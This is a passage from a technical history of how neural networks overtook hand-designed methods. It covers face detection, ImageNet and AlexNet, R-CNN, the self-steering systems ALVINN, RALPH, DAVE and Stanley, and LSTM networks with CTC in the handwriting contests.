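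Through 2011, hand-designed features led on all three of the best-known tests with photographs, so anyone who judged by those scores had good reason to prefer them. But the ImageNet results were a possible sign of their limits. LeCun and colleagues had argued in 1998 that extra data would help a hand-designed system only up to a point, and these systems had gained little from ImageNet, which was hundreds of times larger than Caltech-101. No deep network had yet entered, so nobody could tell whether the features were at fault or the task was just very hard.

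### Faces and painted toys

Neural networks had already done well at finding faces in photographs. In 1994 Régis Vaillant, Christophe Monrocq and LeCun ran a convolutional network over whole pictures to find them. Convolutional networks suit this task because neighbouring windows of a picture overlap, so the network can reuse most of its filter outputs from one window to the next.

Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade at Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known neural face detector in 1998. It examined every window of 20 by 20 pixels, then shrank the picture by a factor of 1.2 and repeated the search to find larger faces. Pictures of faces were easy to collect, but it was hard to choose a representative set of non-faces because almost any other image could be included. The researchers therefore ran the partly trained network on scenery without faces and added its false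 alarms to the training set as examples of non-faces. The detector found between 78% and 90% of the faces in 130 test photographs, depending on how many false alarms they allowed. These results were comparable with those of the best rival methods.

Paul Viola and Michael Jones overtook it in 2001 with a detector about 15 times as fast. A learning procedure chose its features from a large set of simple differences between rectangles. In 2004, Christophe Garcia and Manolis Delakis published a convolutional network that found about 90% of the faces in the standard test photographs with eight false alarms. Viola and Jones's detector found about three quarters of them with ten false alarms, but it still became the standard. LeCun (2013) gave a timeline of face detection with one entry for Viola and Jones, between convolutional networks from 1993 and 1994 and others from 2005 and 2007.

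These results show that learned features worked on real photographs, with their uneven lighting and clutter. They were weaker evidence about object recognition in general, because upright faces look much alike, there is only one category, and pictures of scenery provide as many negative examples as needed. Someone who thought networks were good at small, regular patterns would have expected them to do well on faces, as they had on digits.

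The NORB toys were a more demanding test. LeCun, Fu Jie Huang and Bottou published the first results in 2004, before the runs that Bengio and LeCun reported. They had painted all 50 toys a single colour, so that a truck differed from a car only in shape. They photographed each toy from 36 directions and nine heights, under six kinds of lighting and with two cameras, which produced 194,400 images. On plain backgrounds, an SVM misclassified around 13% of the images and a convolutional network 7%. On heavily cluttered images, the network misclassified 16.7%, and the researchers called the SVM impractical because it needed so much computation. Jarrett and colleagues later reduced the network's error on NORB to 5.6%.

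Within a few years, convolutional networks beat an SVM on NORB and lost to one on Caltech-101. The obvious difference is in the labelled data. NORB had five categories with thousands of labelled views of each, while Caltech-101 had 101 categories with 30 pictures of each. But the SVM's input also differed, since it was raw pixels on NORB and SIFT features on Caltech-101.

### Why a few thousand pictures favoured hand design

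A label that picks one category out of 101 provides at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits of information, so the 3,030 training labels of Caltech-101 provide about 20,000 bits. ImageNet's 1.2 million labels provide about 10 bits each, or 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, five for every bit, and overfitted badly without measures to prevent it. At the same ratio, Caltech-101 would support a network with about 100,000 weights, which is close to LeNet-5's size and probably far too small to recognize 101 kinds of object in photographs.

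SIFT has no weights to learn. The visual words are learned from data, but without labels, and 3,000 photographs provide more than a million descriptors to learn them from. Only the final classifier uses the 20,000 bits of label information, and SVM training limits that classifier's capacity. A person can build into SIFT the knowledge that lighting doesn't change what an object is, whereas a network has to learn this from the same few photographs it uses to learn what a llama looks like.

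Supporters already knew this, and LeCun (2010) proposed new methods for learning from fewer labels. In the interview quoted by Deep Dojo, he says that normalisation, rectification and pretraining brought networks close to the classical systems, and that lots of data and very large networks later made all of these techniques unnecessary.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, tested whether neural networks had done poorly on Caltech-101 for lack of data. A network similar to AlexNet, trained from scratch on 30 images per category, got about 46% right. They then trained the same design on ImageNet, kept all its filters, and retrained only the final classifier on the same Caltech-101 images. This network got about 86% right, better than any earlier system. Since the design was the same in both runs, lack of data had caused most of the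 failure. Nobody could have run this test in 2008, because ImageNet did not exist yet.

### The paper that LeCun withdrew

By the start of 2012, LeCun's group had a convolutional network that beat hand-designed features at scene parsing, the task of labeling every pixel in an ordinary photograph as road, sky, building and so on. Clément Farabet, Camille Couprie, Laurent Najman and LeCun submitted the work to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and reviewers gave it very low scores.

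LeCun responded with a letter to the organisers, which soon became public. He wrote that the system beat all published results on three standard data sets and was ten times faster than its competitors, and that reviewers had counted its lack of hand-designed features against it. He withdrew the paper and announced he was giving up on vision conferences, at least until enough of their reviewers took an interest in learned features. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper the same year.

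Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give a slightly different account in the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They write that the conference rejected LeCun's paper because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system, though LeCun withdrew it before a final decision. Both accounts come from researchers who favored neural networks, so the reviewers may have had other complaints, but the results were good enough for another leading conference to accept the paper.

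Scene parsing fits the explanation from labels. One of the three data sets had about 2,500 training photographs, no more than Caltech-101, but someone had labelled every pixel. At 256 by 256 pixels each, that makes some 160 million labelled points. Neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other's information, so the true amount is much smaller, but it was enough for a network to learn its own features. It was also the clearest advance warning for the vision community, and it came only months before AlexNet. (Schmidhuber's group had won image contests with networks trained on graphics cards in 2011, as Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, recounts, though on narrower tasks than ImageNet.)

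### AlexNet

LeCun's laboratory, which had the most experience with convolutional networks, did not enter the ImageNet contest. Hinton told Mitchell in an interview that LeCun saw convolutional networks could win it as soon as the data set came out, and tried to get his graduate students and postdocs to do the work, but they all declined. Hinton didn't give their reasons. He was recalling events in someone else's laboratory more than a decade later, but he had little motive to invent a story that credits a rival with foresight.

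The Toronto group nearly passed it up too. By Hinton's account, Sutskever realised that backpropagation would win, while Hinton himself "didn't really want to work on it". Sutskever wanted Krizhevsky, who had been training networks on tiny images, to take it on, and Krizhevsky received the data already prepared. Hinton bought two graphics cards, which Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom, and Krizhevsky wrote what Hinton believes was the fastest code for the job at the time.

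AlexNet has five layers of filters followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, the last with 1,000 units for the 1,000 categories. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. As in LeNet-5, the filters hold few of the weights, only about 2.3 million of the 60 million. The network differed from LeNet-5 in several ways besides size:

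- **The curve.** Each hidden unit computes $f(z) = \max(0, z)$ in place of an S-shaped curve, whose flat ends almost wipe out the error signal. The new function has a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a trial on small images, a network with it reached a training error of 25% six times as fast.
- **Two cards.** The network was too big for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so half the filters ran on each, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.
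- **Extra images.** The program cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and flipped half of them, which gives $32 \times 32 \times 2 = 2{,}048$ versions of each image. It also varied the colour of the light. Without the patches, the overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network.
- **Dropout.** In the first two fully connected layers, the program switched off a random half of the units each time it processed an image. No unit could then rely on a particular partner. This doubled the number of steps that training needed.

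The team used no unsupervised pretraining, although they expected it to help. Depth mattered, since removing any middle layer raised the top-1 error rate by about two percentage points.

| Test images | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 contest | Winner, SIFT and other features with an SVM | 28.2% |
| 2010 contest | Best later result with hand-designed features | 25.7% |
| 2010 contest | AlexNet | 17.0% |
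| 2012 contest | Second-best entry, Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
| 2012 contest | One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| 2012 contest | Average of five | 16.4% |
| 2012 contest | Those five and two more, pretrained on a larger part of ImageNet | 15.3% |

Accounts of the contest give the winning error rate as either 15.3% or 16.4%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses 16.4%. The 15.3% figure includes networks trained on extra labelled images, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the runner-up. Averaging several networks also lowered AlexNet's error, but the Fisher vector entry averaged several classifiers too, and a single AlexNet still beat it by eight percentage points.

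On digits, the difference between 56 errors and 40 might have been luck. This test had at least 100,000 images, so the standard error of each score was below 0.15 of a percentage point, and luck cannot explain a gap of eight to eleven points. The images were ordinary photographs of a thousand kinds of thing, as the sceptics had asked for. The competing methods were well-run SVMs and similar classifiers using the best hand-designed features. The comparisons on NORB had lacked such features. A network that worked only on small, regular patterns would almost never have produced this result, so the likelihood ratio was very large.

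The first layer of filters, which was learned rather than designed, contained detectors for edges at many angles and for blobs of colour. These resembled the first step of SIFT and appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012 to a packed room of vision researchers. According to Metz, as quoted by Understanding AI, LeCun stood up afterwards and said, "This is proof." Pascal Fua, a vision researcher, told CVPR Daily that as a student he had heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He said 2012 felt like a tsunami.

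### Whether it would carry over to detection

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley and one of the sceptics, had once told Hinton that only results on the real-world data sets it used would convince the field. Hinton now had such results, but the sceptics still had two reasonable doubts. The advantage might not carry over to PASCAL VOC, because finding every object and its outline is harder than naming the main object in a picture, and because PASCAL VOC had far fewer labelled images than ImageNet. Other groups might also fail to reproduce the success, because training a deep network seemed to be delicate work.

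The answer to the first came from Malik's own group. Its lead author was Girshick, who had helped to build the part-based detector that used HOG. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, which appeared at CVPR in 2014, described a detector called R-CNN. It works as follows:

1. A conventional algorithm groups similar neighbouring pixels and proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
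2. The program stretches each region to the size that the network expects and runs it through a version of AlexNet, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
3. One SVM for each category scores those numbers.
4. Where boxes of the same category overlap heavily, the program keeps only the one with the highest score.

Because labels were scarce, they first trained the network on ImageNet's classification task, then continued training it in small steps on regions from PASCAL images. This is pretraining again, but with labels and on a different task.

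PASCAL scores detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is high only if a system finds most of the objects in each category with few false alarms. R-CNN reached 53.3% on the 2012 data, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best, which was therefore at most about 41%. On the 2007 data, the HOG part model scored about 34%. Features from a network trained only on ImageNet scored about 45%, and further training on PASCAL raised this to 54%. More than half of the gain over the HOG model therefore came from features learned for a different task on different photographs.

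The second worry also faded quickly. Zeiler and Fergus beat AlexNet on ImageNet within about a year. Hinton told Mitchell that, in about the same time, Andrew Zisserman's group was building better networks than Toronto's, although Zisserman had been another vigorous opponent. Hinton says that Malik and Zisserman looked at the results and conceded, which he thinks almost never happens in science.

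Girshick and colleagues kept much of the older approach. A conventional algorithm still proposed the regions, and an SVM still classified them. They replaced only HOG, the hand-designed image features.

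## Learning to drive, from ALVINN to off-road robots

By 1989 a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University had steered a van along a path through the woods. Unlike in labelling photographs, an error in steering makes the next decision harder, because it changes what the camera sees a moment later. A road seen through a windscreen is still a fairly regular pattern, so despite this result a sceptic could maintain that networks were good only at small, regular patterns such as digits and upright faces.

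### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, called the network ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). The version in his 1989 conference paper, *ALVINN*, was an MLP with one hidden layer of 29 units. Its main input was a camera picture shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and it also received a coarse map of distances from a laser range finder. The output was a row of 45 units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right.

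ALVINN is best known for learning by watching a person drive, but the 1989 version did not do that. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial road pictures. It then drove 400 metres of campus path at half a metre per second, which is slower than a walk. The university's hand-programmed system had covered the same course at twice that speed, though on a much faster computer. Pomerleau stressed the saving in labour, since half an hour of training had roughly matched many months of programming and tuning. (The half hour leaves out the work of writing the program that drew the artificial roads.)

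A network trained on artificial pictures of gentle bends did poorly on a sharp real one, and producing pictures of anything more complicated than a single-lane road would have needed a far more elaborate generator. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau switched to real pictures, with a human driver's steering as the correct answer. The new network used no range finder and had 5 hidden units, 30 outputs and about 5,000 weights, a twelfth as many as LeNet-5.

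A good driver is a poor teacher in one respect, because someone who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. A long straight stretch is also harmful, since the network forgets about bends. Pomerleau dealt with both problems like this:

1. Take one camera picture and make 14 shifted copies of it, as if the van stood up to 1.75 metres to the left or right of its true position.
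2. Work out for each copy the steering that would bring the van back to the centre.
3. Put the 15 pictures into a store of 200, replacing the ten that the network already handles best and five chosen at random. The random choice gradually clears out moments when the driver steered badly.
4. Run backpropagation once over the whole store, then take the next picture.

The network learned to drive in about fifty rounds of training, each using one original picture. This took five minutes, with the driver going at 4 miles per hour.

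Step 2 needs a correct answer for a position in which no driver ever sat. Pomerleau, in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, a later chapter, gives the geometry. Choose a point on the centre of the road a distance $l$ ahead, and let $d$ be how far to one side of it the van would pass if it drove straight on. A circular arc of radius $r$ that starts along the van's heading and goes through the point must satisfy $r^2 = l^2 + (r-d)^2$, so

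$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

Say the driver is going straight down the middle at 20 miles per hour, the program aims 20 metres ahead, and it shifts the picture by one metre. The turning radius is then $r = 401/2$, or about 200 metres, a gentle curve back to the centre.

The row of output units also made learning easier. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a smooth hill of activation centred on the correct direction, rather than to switch on a single unit. The target for a unit $u$ places away from that direction was $e^{-u^2/10}$, and the van steered towards the hill's centre of mass. Two slightly different views of a road therefore needed only slightly different outputs.

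Shifting the copies sideways left a blank strip at the edge of each picture. The program at first filled the strip with the nearest visible pixels, which smeared the white line at the roadside. The length of the smear depended on the size of the shift, so it indicated the correct steering. The network learned to rely on the smear and then drove badly, because real roads have no smears. When Pomerleau filled the strip along lines parallel to the road, the average steering error on 100 real pictures fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

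The 1991 network drove at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other camera- or laser-guided system had driven it. According to *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System*, it reached 70 miles per hour on newer vehicles and drove over 90 miles without human intervention.

Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. The hidden units learned to detect painted lines on the highway and road edges on the single-lane roads, without anyone choosing those features. This is evidence that the learning procedure was general, but each network was limited to the kind of road it had just been trained on. At a fork, the 1989 version could swing back and forth between the two branches.

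### Who steered across America

In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself, a trip they promoted as "No Hands Across America". It would be easy to credit this to ALVINN, but Carnegie Mellon University's *No Hands Across America!* states that the program was RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), while the researchers worked the throttle and brake. RALPH was not a neural network. Pomerleau, Kumar and colleagues (1995), in *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures*, a report for the US transport department, explain how it worked:

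1. Sample the road from about 20 to 70 metres ahead into a picture of 30 by 32 pixels, in such a way that lane lines run parallel instead of converging.
2. Guess several curvatures. For each guess, slide the rows of the picture sideways to undo the bend, then add up the brightness in each column. The right guess makes the lines vertical, so the totals jump sharply from one column to the next.
3. Compare the 32 column totals with a stored set from a moment when the vehicle was in the middle of its lane. The sideways shift that gives the best match is the vehicle's distance from the centre.

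The report came from a project to build a device that would warn drivers who were drifting off the road. ALVINN located the lane to within 10 to 25 centimetres, and simulated fog hardly affected it until visibility fell to about 300 metres. But it needed about two minutes of training for each new type of road, during which it could give no warnings, and it had to learn from a driver who might be drunk or half asleep. To adapt to a new road, RALPH only had to replace 32 numbers, which it could do in a tenth of a second. It could also prepare the new numbers in advance from the appearance of the road 70 to 100 metres ahead.

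On the trip, RALPH tracked the road for 98.2% of 2,850 miles. The researchers counted a stretch as tracked when RALPH's steering agreed with the driver's, but RALPH was doing most of the steering itself, so the figure is only a rough guide. They give Washington as the starting point, while the university gives Pittsburgh. RALPH followed oil stains where California's lane markers were invisible, and tyre tracks on wet pavement. Ten miles of new, unpainted highway at night in Kansas accounted for a good part of its failures.

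Without the trip, the network's longest run is about 90 miles, which is still impressive for its time. Pomerleau knew the network best, and his decision to give it up is more damaging. According to the car magazine Jalopnik, he had an idea while driving through a snowstorm in the Rocky Mountains, abandoned ALVINN immediately and built RALPH between January and April or May of 1995. RALPH soon equalled ALVINN on local roads, and Pomerleau had every reason to keep the network if it was ahead.

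After Carnegie Mellon switched from ALVINN to RALPH, *Life in the Fast Lane* (Jochem and Pomerleau, 1996) still presented the neural network as a robust driver that could change lanes and handle intersections. The lab switched because of the time ALVINN took to adapt, and there is no sign that the network located the road less accurately. Pomerleau had built into RALPH the knowledge that the useful features of a road run parallel to it, while ALVINN had to learn this again on every new road. Built-in knowledge gave SIFT the same kind of advantage over networks on small sets of photographs. A larger network trained on pictures of every sort of road would not have needed retraining, but Pomerleau's networks learned from a few dozen pictures at a time.

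Hand-written programs also held the speed record. In the 1980s, Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany had reached 60 miles per hour on the autobahn by tracking painted lines. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* describes a later car from the same line of work that drove more than 1,600 kilometres under visual control, at up to 180 kilometres per hour, by following edges in black-and-white pictures. Unlike RALPH, it controlled its speed as well as its steering. By the end of 1995, anyone building a car to follow highways had two strong examples to copy, neither of which used a neural network.

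### DAVE

Open country has no lane lines or other parallel features, so RALPH's method would have been little use there. In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a short project to test whether a network could learn to avoid obstacles off the road. LeCun and a small company, Net-Scale Technologies, built a radio-controlled truck half a metre long and named it DAVE. The hardware cost about $30,000.

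*Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes a truck trained to steer by imitating a human driver. A person drove the truck remotely through parks, back gardens and building sites, going straight until an obstacle came near and then turning. A convolutional network learned to predict the person's steering from 95,000 pairs of 149-by-58-pixel images from two cameras. The network had about 72,000 weights, slightly more than LeNet-5. Nobody designed features, calibrated the cameras or wrote rules for avoiding trees. The truck then drove itself at about two metres per second.

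LeCun and colleagues gave the network images from only one moment at a time so that it couldn't tell how fast the truck was turning. People steer smoothly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next one very well. A network that saw several successive frames could have worked out that rate and learned to maintain it, and the truck would have driven in circles. As with ALVINN's smears, the network would have scored well on recorded driving by following a rule that fails when the network is driving.

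On 32,000 test pairs, the network's choice of left, straight or right differed from the driver's 35.8% of the time. This overstates the failures, because the network could pass a tree on the other side or turn slightly earlier than the driver and still be right. But the paper gives no score for a system that always goes straight, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. Videos of the truck getting through cluttered back gardens were better evidence. The truck once took a path between obstacles so tight that a human driver could not repeat it.

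*Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), Net-Scale Technologies' final report to DARPA, describes a completely new data set that the team recorded after improving the cameras' radio links and the driver's technique. The same network went from 42% correct on the old test pictures to 64% on the new ones. The new test pictures were also cleaner, so the gain can't be attributed to better training data alone. Removing one of the cameras lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the network was mostly interpreting the scene and made little use of distance.

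The team also recorded the trained network driving while a person corrected its mistakes, then retrained it on the recording. The new network drove straight ahead and almost never avoided obstacles, because most of the recording showed the truck going straight with no correction. A second attempt, which gave weight only to the corrections, worked better but was still worse than plain imitation.

DAVE was not reliable enough to replace systems built from separate modules. In cluttered surroundings it averaged about 20 metres between crashes. LeCun and colleagues called it one component of a future system that would also need maps, route planning and a way to measure its own movement. According to the project page at NYU, DAVE contributed to DARPA's decision to launch a larger programme, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), in December 2004. The decision came from LAGR's manager, Larry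 Jackel, who already knew what these networks could do because his group at Bell Labs had produced the check reader.

### Labelling distant terrain from near terrain

A robot with two cameras measures distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures. On DAVE, with cameras 11 centimetres apart and a very wide view, something 3 metres away shifted by about 5 pixels. At 9 metres the shift was about 1.6 pixels, and at 30 metres it was half a pixel, too small to distinguish from noise. A robot that relies on this method cannot judge distances far ahead, so it drives into dead ends that a person would have seen from the start.

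Raia Hadsell, LeCun and colleagues described a remedy in 2009, in *Learning Long-Range Vision for Autonomous Off-Road Driving*. Their LAGR robot taught itself what distant ground looked like from the ground close by:

1. Use the two cameras to measure the terrain out to about 12 metres, and label each patch as ground or obstacle according to its height.
2. Rescale the picture so that a tree 50 metres away appears about as large as one 10 metres away.
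3. Pass each patch through a convolutional network, trained beforehand on pictures from earlier drives, to turn it into a short list of features.
4. Train a simple classifier on the nearby patches, whose labels are known, and apply it to the distant ones. Repeat this on every frame.

With only two classes, such a classifier is a single unit with an S-shaped response, whose output is the probability that a patch is an obstacle. Each labelled patch adjusts its weights slightly. If the stereo cameras measure a patch of tall grass 8 metres away as passable, the robot soon treats similar grass 60 metres away as passable too. The classifier could identify paths and obstacles more than 100 metres away, and it adapted to new surroundings within seconds. Because the slow learning had happened in advance, the robot avoided the long retraining that had been considered a weakness of ALVINN. The stereo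 cameras also supplied the correct answers that ALVINN had needed from a human driver.

DARPA gave every LAGR team the same robot and the same baseline software, a conventional system that used stereo vision. Government staff then ran each team's program on courses the team had never seen. To continue past the first phase, a team had to be at least 10% faster than the baseline on average. All eight teams were, and some were more than twice as fast as the baseline in later tests.

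That is a good result for the programme but weak evidence for neural networks in particular, because all eight teams passed, and they used a variety of methods. SRI International performed best in the final blind tests. Its system centred on careful stereo vision, precise tracking of the robot's own movement, and good mapping and planning, with learning in a supporting role. NYU's network had replaced one part of a complete robot, and the robot's speed depended at least as much on the other parts.

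### Stanley

In October 2005 five vehicles finished DARPA's Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles over 132 miles of desert. The year before, the best vehicle had managed about seven miles. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford, won in just under seven hours. It followed a list of GPS points from DARPA and used five laser scanners on its roof to measure the ground ahead. The lasers could detect obstacles only up to about 22 metres away, which limited the car to roughly 25 miles per hour.

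To go faster, Stanley also learned to recognise distant road from the appearance of the road nearby. It took the patch of ground that its lasers had shown to be drivable, collected the colours of the matching pixels in a camera image, and summarised them as a few clusters. It classified distant pixels of similar colour as road. If the road ahead looked clear, the car could speed up. If not, it slowed down until the lasers could scan the ground. The camera was not used for steering.

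The most useful idea in NYU's robot worked without a neural network. Desert road stays much the same colour for miles, so a few colour clusters were enough to recognise it. Woodland is harder because grass and bushes can be the same green, so a network that recognises texture and shape is more useful there. Thrun's team believed in learning, and also used recordings of human driving to tune its laser-based terrain classification. The team used learning for the parts that were hard to specify and wrote the rest by hand, and after the race this was the obvious design to copy. Networks that turned pixels directly into steering had to compete with it, and in 2005 the best of them drove a toy truck.

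Carmakers and robotaxi companies have since returned to learned driving on a large scale. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its driver-assistance software with a network trained on video of human drivers, and in June 2025 it began a small robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee in each car. Wayve, a British company, is developing similar networks for carmakers. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that Thrun started, also relies heavily on neural networks but keeps lasers, radar and separate checks on the networks' output. By early 2026 its driverless cars were giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week. The companies still disagree about whether a single network should turn camera images directly into steering commands, as ALVINN and DAVE did.

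## Recurrent networks in handwriting contests

Like the LAGR teams, handwriting researchers could have outsiders judge their programs. In contests at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR), each group submitted a program, and the organisers scored them all on secret images. Groups therefore couldn't tune their systems on the test images, as some may have done with MNIST, or make their own results look better by running a rival's method badly. In 2009, recurrent neural networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group won three of these contests.

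### Where one letter ends

Joined-up words are harder to divide into characters than the amounts on checks, because a program needs to know where a letter ends to recognise it, and often has to recognise it to know where it ends. In *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition*, Graves, Liwicki and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "defence" that is easy to read as a whole, although its n is ambiguous when shown alone.

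The standard solution was the hidden Markov model (HMM), borrowed from speech recognition. It treats each letter as a short chain of hidden states, each of which produces certain kinds of ink strips with certain probabilities. The program looks for the chain of states that best fits the whole line, which identifies the letters and their boundaries together. The weakness is the assumption that each strip depends only on the current state, so information about the surrounding letters has to come from elsewhere, usually from features that people design.

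### The LSTM cell

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. Its hidden units receive the new input and their own outputs from the previous step, so earlier inputs can influence later answers. During training, the error signal travels back through all those steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to 0.003% of its strength, while a factor of 1.1 increases it about 14,000-fold. Graves and colleagues put the practical limit for ordinary recurrent networks at about ten steps.

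Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, long short-term memory (LSTM). It replaces the ordinary hidden unit with a memory cell whose content $s_t$ changes mainly by addition:

$$s_t = f_t\,s_{t-1} + i_t \tanh(a_t), \qquad y_t = o_t \tanh(s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is a weighted sum of the new input and the layer's previous outputs, and $y_t$ is the cell's output. The other three quantities are gates, which are units with S-shaped curves and outputs between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new material enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$, a later addition, sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much the rest of the network receives. If the content is 0.8 and the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the content will still be 0.8 a hundred steps later. The error signal passing back through the cell is then also multiplied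 by 1 at each step, so it neither fades nor explodes. Training adjusts the gates' weights along with all the others, so the network learns what to keep.

To recognize handwriting, Graves and colleagues used two LSTM layers that read each line in opposite directions, so the output at any point could depend on the letters on both sides.

### Training without marking the letters

Training a recurrent network to read handwriting used to require a correct answer for every step, so somebody had to mark where each letter began and ended. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves, Schmidhuber and two colleagues introduced in 2006, needs only the text. At every step the output layer gives a probability to each character and to an extra symbol, the blank, which means "no letter here". A path picks one symbol per step, and its probability is the product of those symbols' probabilities.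 To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so a double letter needs a blank between its two letters.

Take an input with two steps, and suppose that at each step the network gives 0.6 to "a" and 0.4 to the blank.

| First step | Second step | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | a |
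| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | (nothing) |

The text "a" has a total probability of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. If "a" is the right answer, training increases the logarithm of that total. The paths with "a" at the first step account for 0.60 of the 0.84, or 71%, so backpropagation pushes the probability of "a" at the first step up from 0.60 towards 0.71. The training data doesn't need to mark which of the two steps contains the letter.

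Real words have too many paths to list. A ten-letter word without double letters can be spread over 100 steps in about $4 \times 10^{21}$ ways. Instead, the program can put a blank before, between and after the letters, which gives 21 positions, and keep a running total for each position of the probabilities of all partial paths that have reached it. It computes each step's totals from those of the step before, so it needs only about 2,100 totals.

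When a network reads a new word, the most probable path may not spell the most probable word. Suppose that at each of two steps the network gives a probability of 0.4 to "a" and 0.6 to the blank, which stands for no letter. The likeliest single path is two blanks, at 0.36, but the three paths that spell "a" add up to 0.64. Recognisers therefore compare the total probabilities of whole words, usually from a dictionary.

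### Arabic by authors who could not read it

A network that reads a scanned word column by column can easily misread it, because moving the word up by one pixel changes every column. In their 2008 conference paper *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves and Schmidhuber extended the LSTM cell to two dimensions. Each cell receives content from a horizontal neighbour and a vertical one, with a separate forget gate for each, and four layers scan the picture from its four corners. Three such stages, each with a coarser grid than the last, reduce the picture to a single row of outputs for CTC. The network took raw pixels as input, had 159,369 weights, and trained for 85 passes of about an hour each on a desktop computer.

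Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested a multidimensional recurrent network on the 2007 ICDAR Arabic handwriting contest, in which programs had to identify handwritten names of Tunisian towns and villages from a list of 937. The network got 91.4% right, against 87.2% for the contest's winner, a system from Siemens. On a second set, written in the United Arab Emirates, it got 78.8% against 73.9%. Eight groups had entered 13 systems in the contest, most of them based on hidden Markov models.

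Graves and Schmidhuber were too late to enter the 2007 contest, but the organisers agreed to score their finished network on the secret images afterwards. They knew what score they had to beat and had extra months to do it, while the 2007 entrants had no chance to respond. A failure might never have been published. The test was still fairer than most published benchmarks because the organisers kept the test images.

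Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber did not understand Arabic, which is some evidence against the sceptics' complaint that networks won through hand-tailoring. They at first trained the network on transcriptions in the wrong order, having forgotten that Arabic runs from right to left. It still got only 17.8% of characters wrong, compared with 10.7% after they corrected the mistake. They said that hidden Markov model (HMM) systems, by contrast, needed new features for every alphabet. The data did include some knowledge of the script, because the labels distinguished the shapes a letter takes at the beginning, middle and end of a word.

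### Four contests in 2009

Rivals competed against the group's LSTM networks at the 2009 conference. Graves's *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the scores from all four contests the group entered. The table shows the share of test items that the best LSTM network and the best rival each got wrong.

| Task | Rival groups | LSTM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic words, scanned | 6 | 6.6% | 10.6% |
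| French words, scanned, largest dictionary | 7 | 9.0% | 16.8% |
| Persian and Arabic letters, one at a time | 3 | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Persian and Arabic digits, one at a time | 3 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Arabic words, recorded pen movements | 2 | 4.3% | 1.0% |

Letters and digits were part of the same contest. The network won because of its results on the letters, although it placed third of four on the digits.

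The French result is the strongest. The test had 7,464 words from handwritten letters, so the standard error of the network's 7.8-point lead is about half a point, and luck cannot explain it. The lead over the runner-up, a group from Valencia, also widened as the task got harder, from 1.9 points with 100 words to choose from to 7.1 points with 1,612 words and 7.8 points with 5,534.

The Arabic win adds less to the 2008 result than it seems to, because the smallest of the three LSTM entries was almost certainly the same network tested on the same secret images. It had 159,369 weights and scored 91.43% and 78.83% on the two test sets, the same figures as the year before. The contest did show that a larger version, with twice as many units in each hidden layer, could reach 93.4%, and that rival systems had improved by only about two points since 2007. The larger network also took 0.37 seconds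 per word, against 2.6 seconds for the runner-up.

The network's advantage almost vanished on single characters. This makes sense if its strength lay in finding and reading letters at the same time, because single characters are already separated.

### Ten points ahead in their own test

In a 2009 journal article, Graves and colleagues also directly compared an LSTM network with CTC to an HMM. Both transcribed whole lines of English using a 20,000-word dictionary. On lines written on a whiteboard and recorded with a special pen, the network got 79.7% of words right and the HMM got 65.0%. On scanned pages, the scores were 74.1% and 64.5%.

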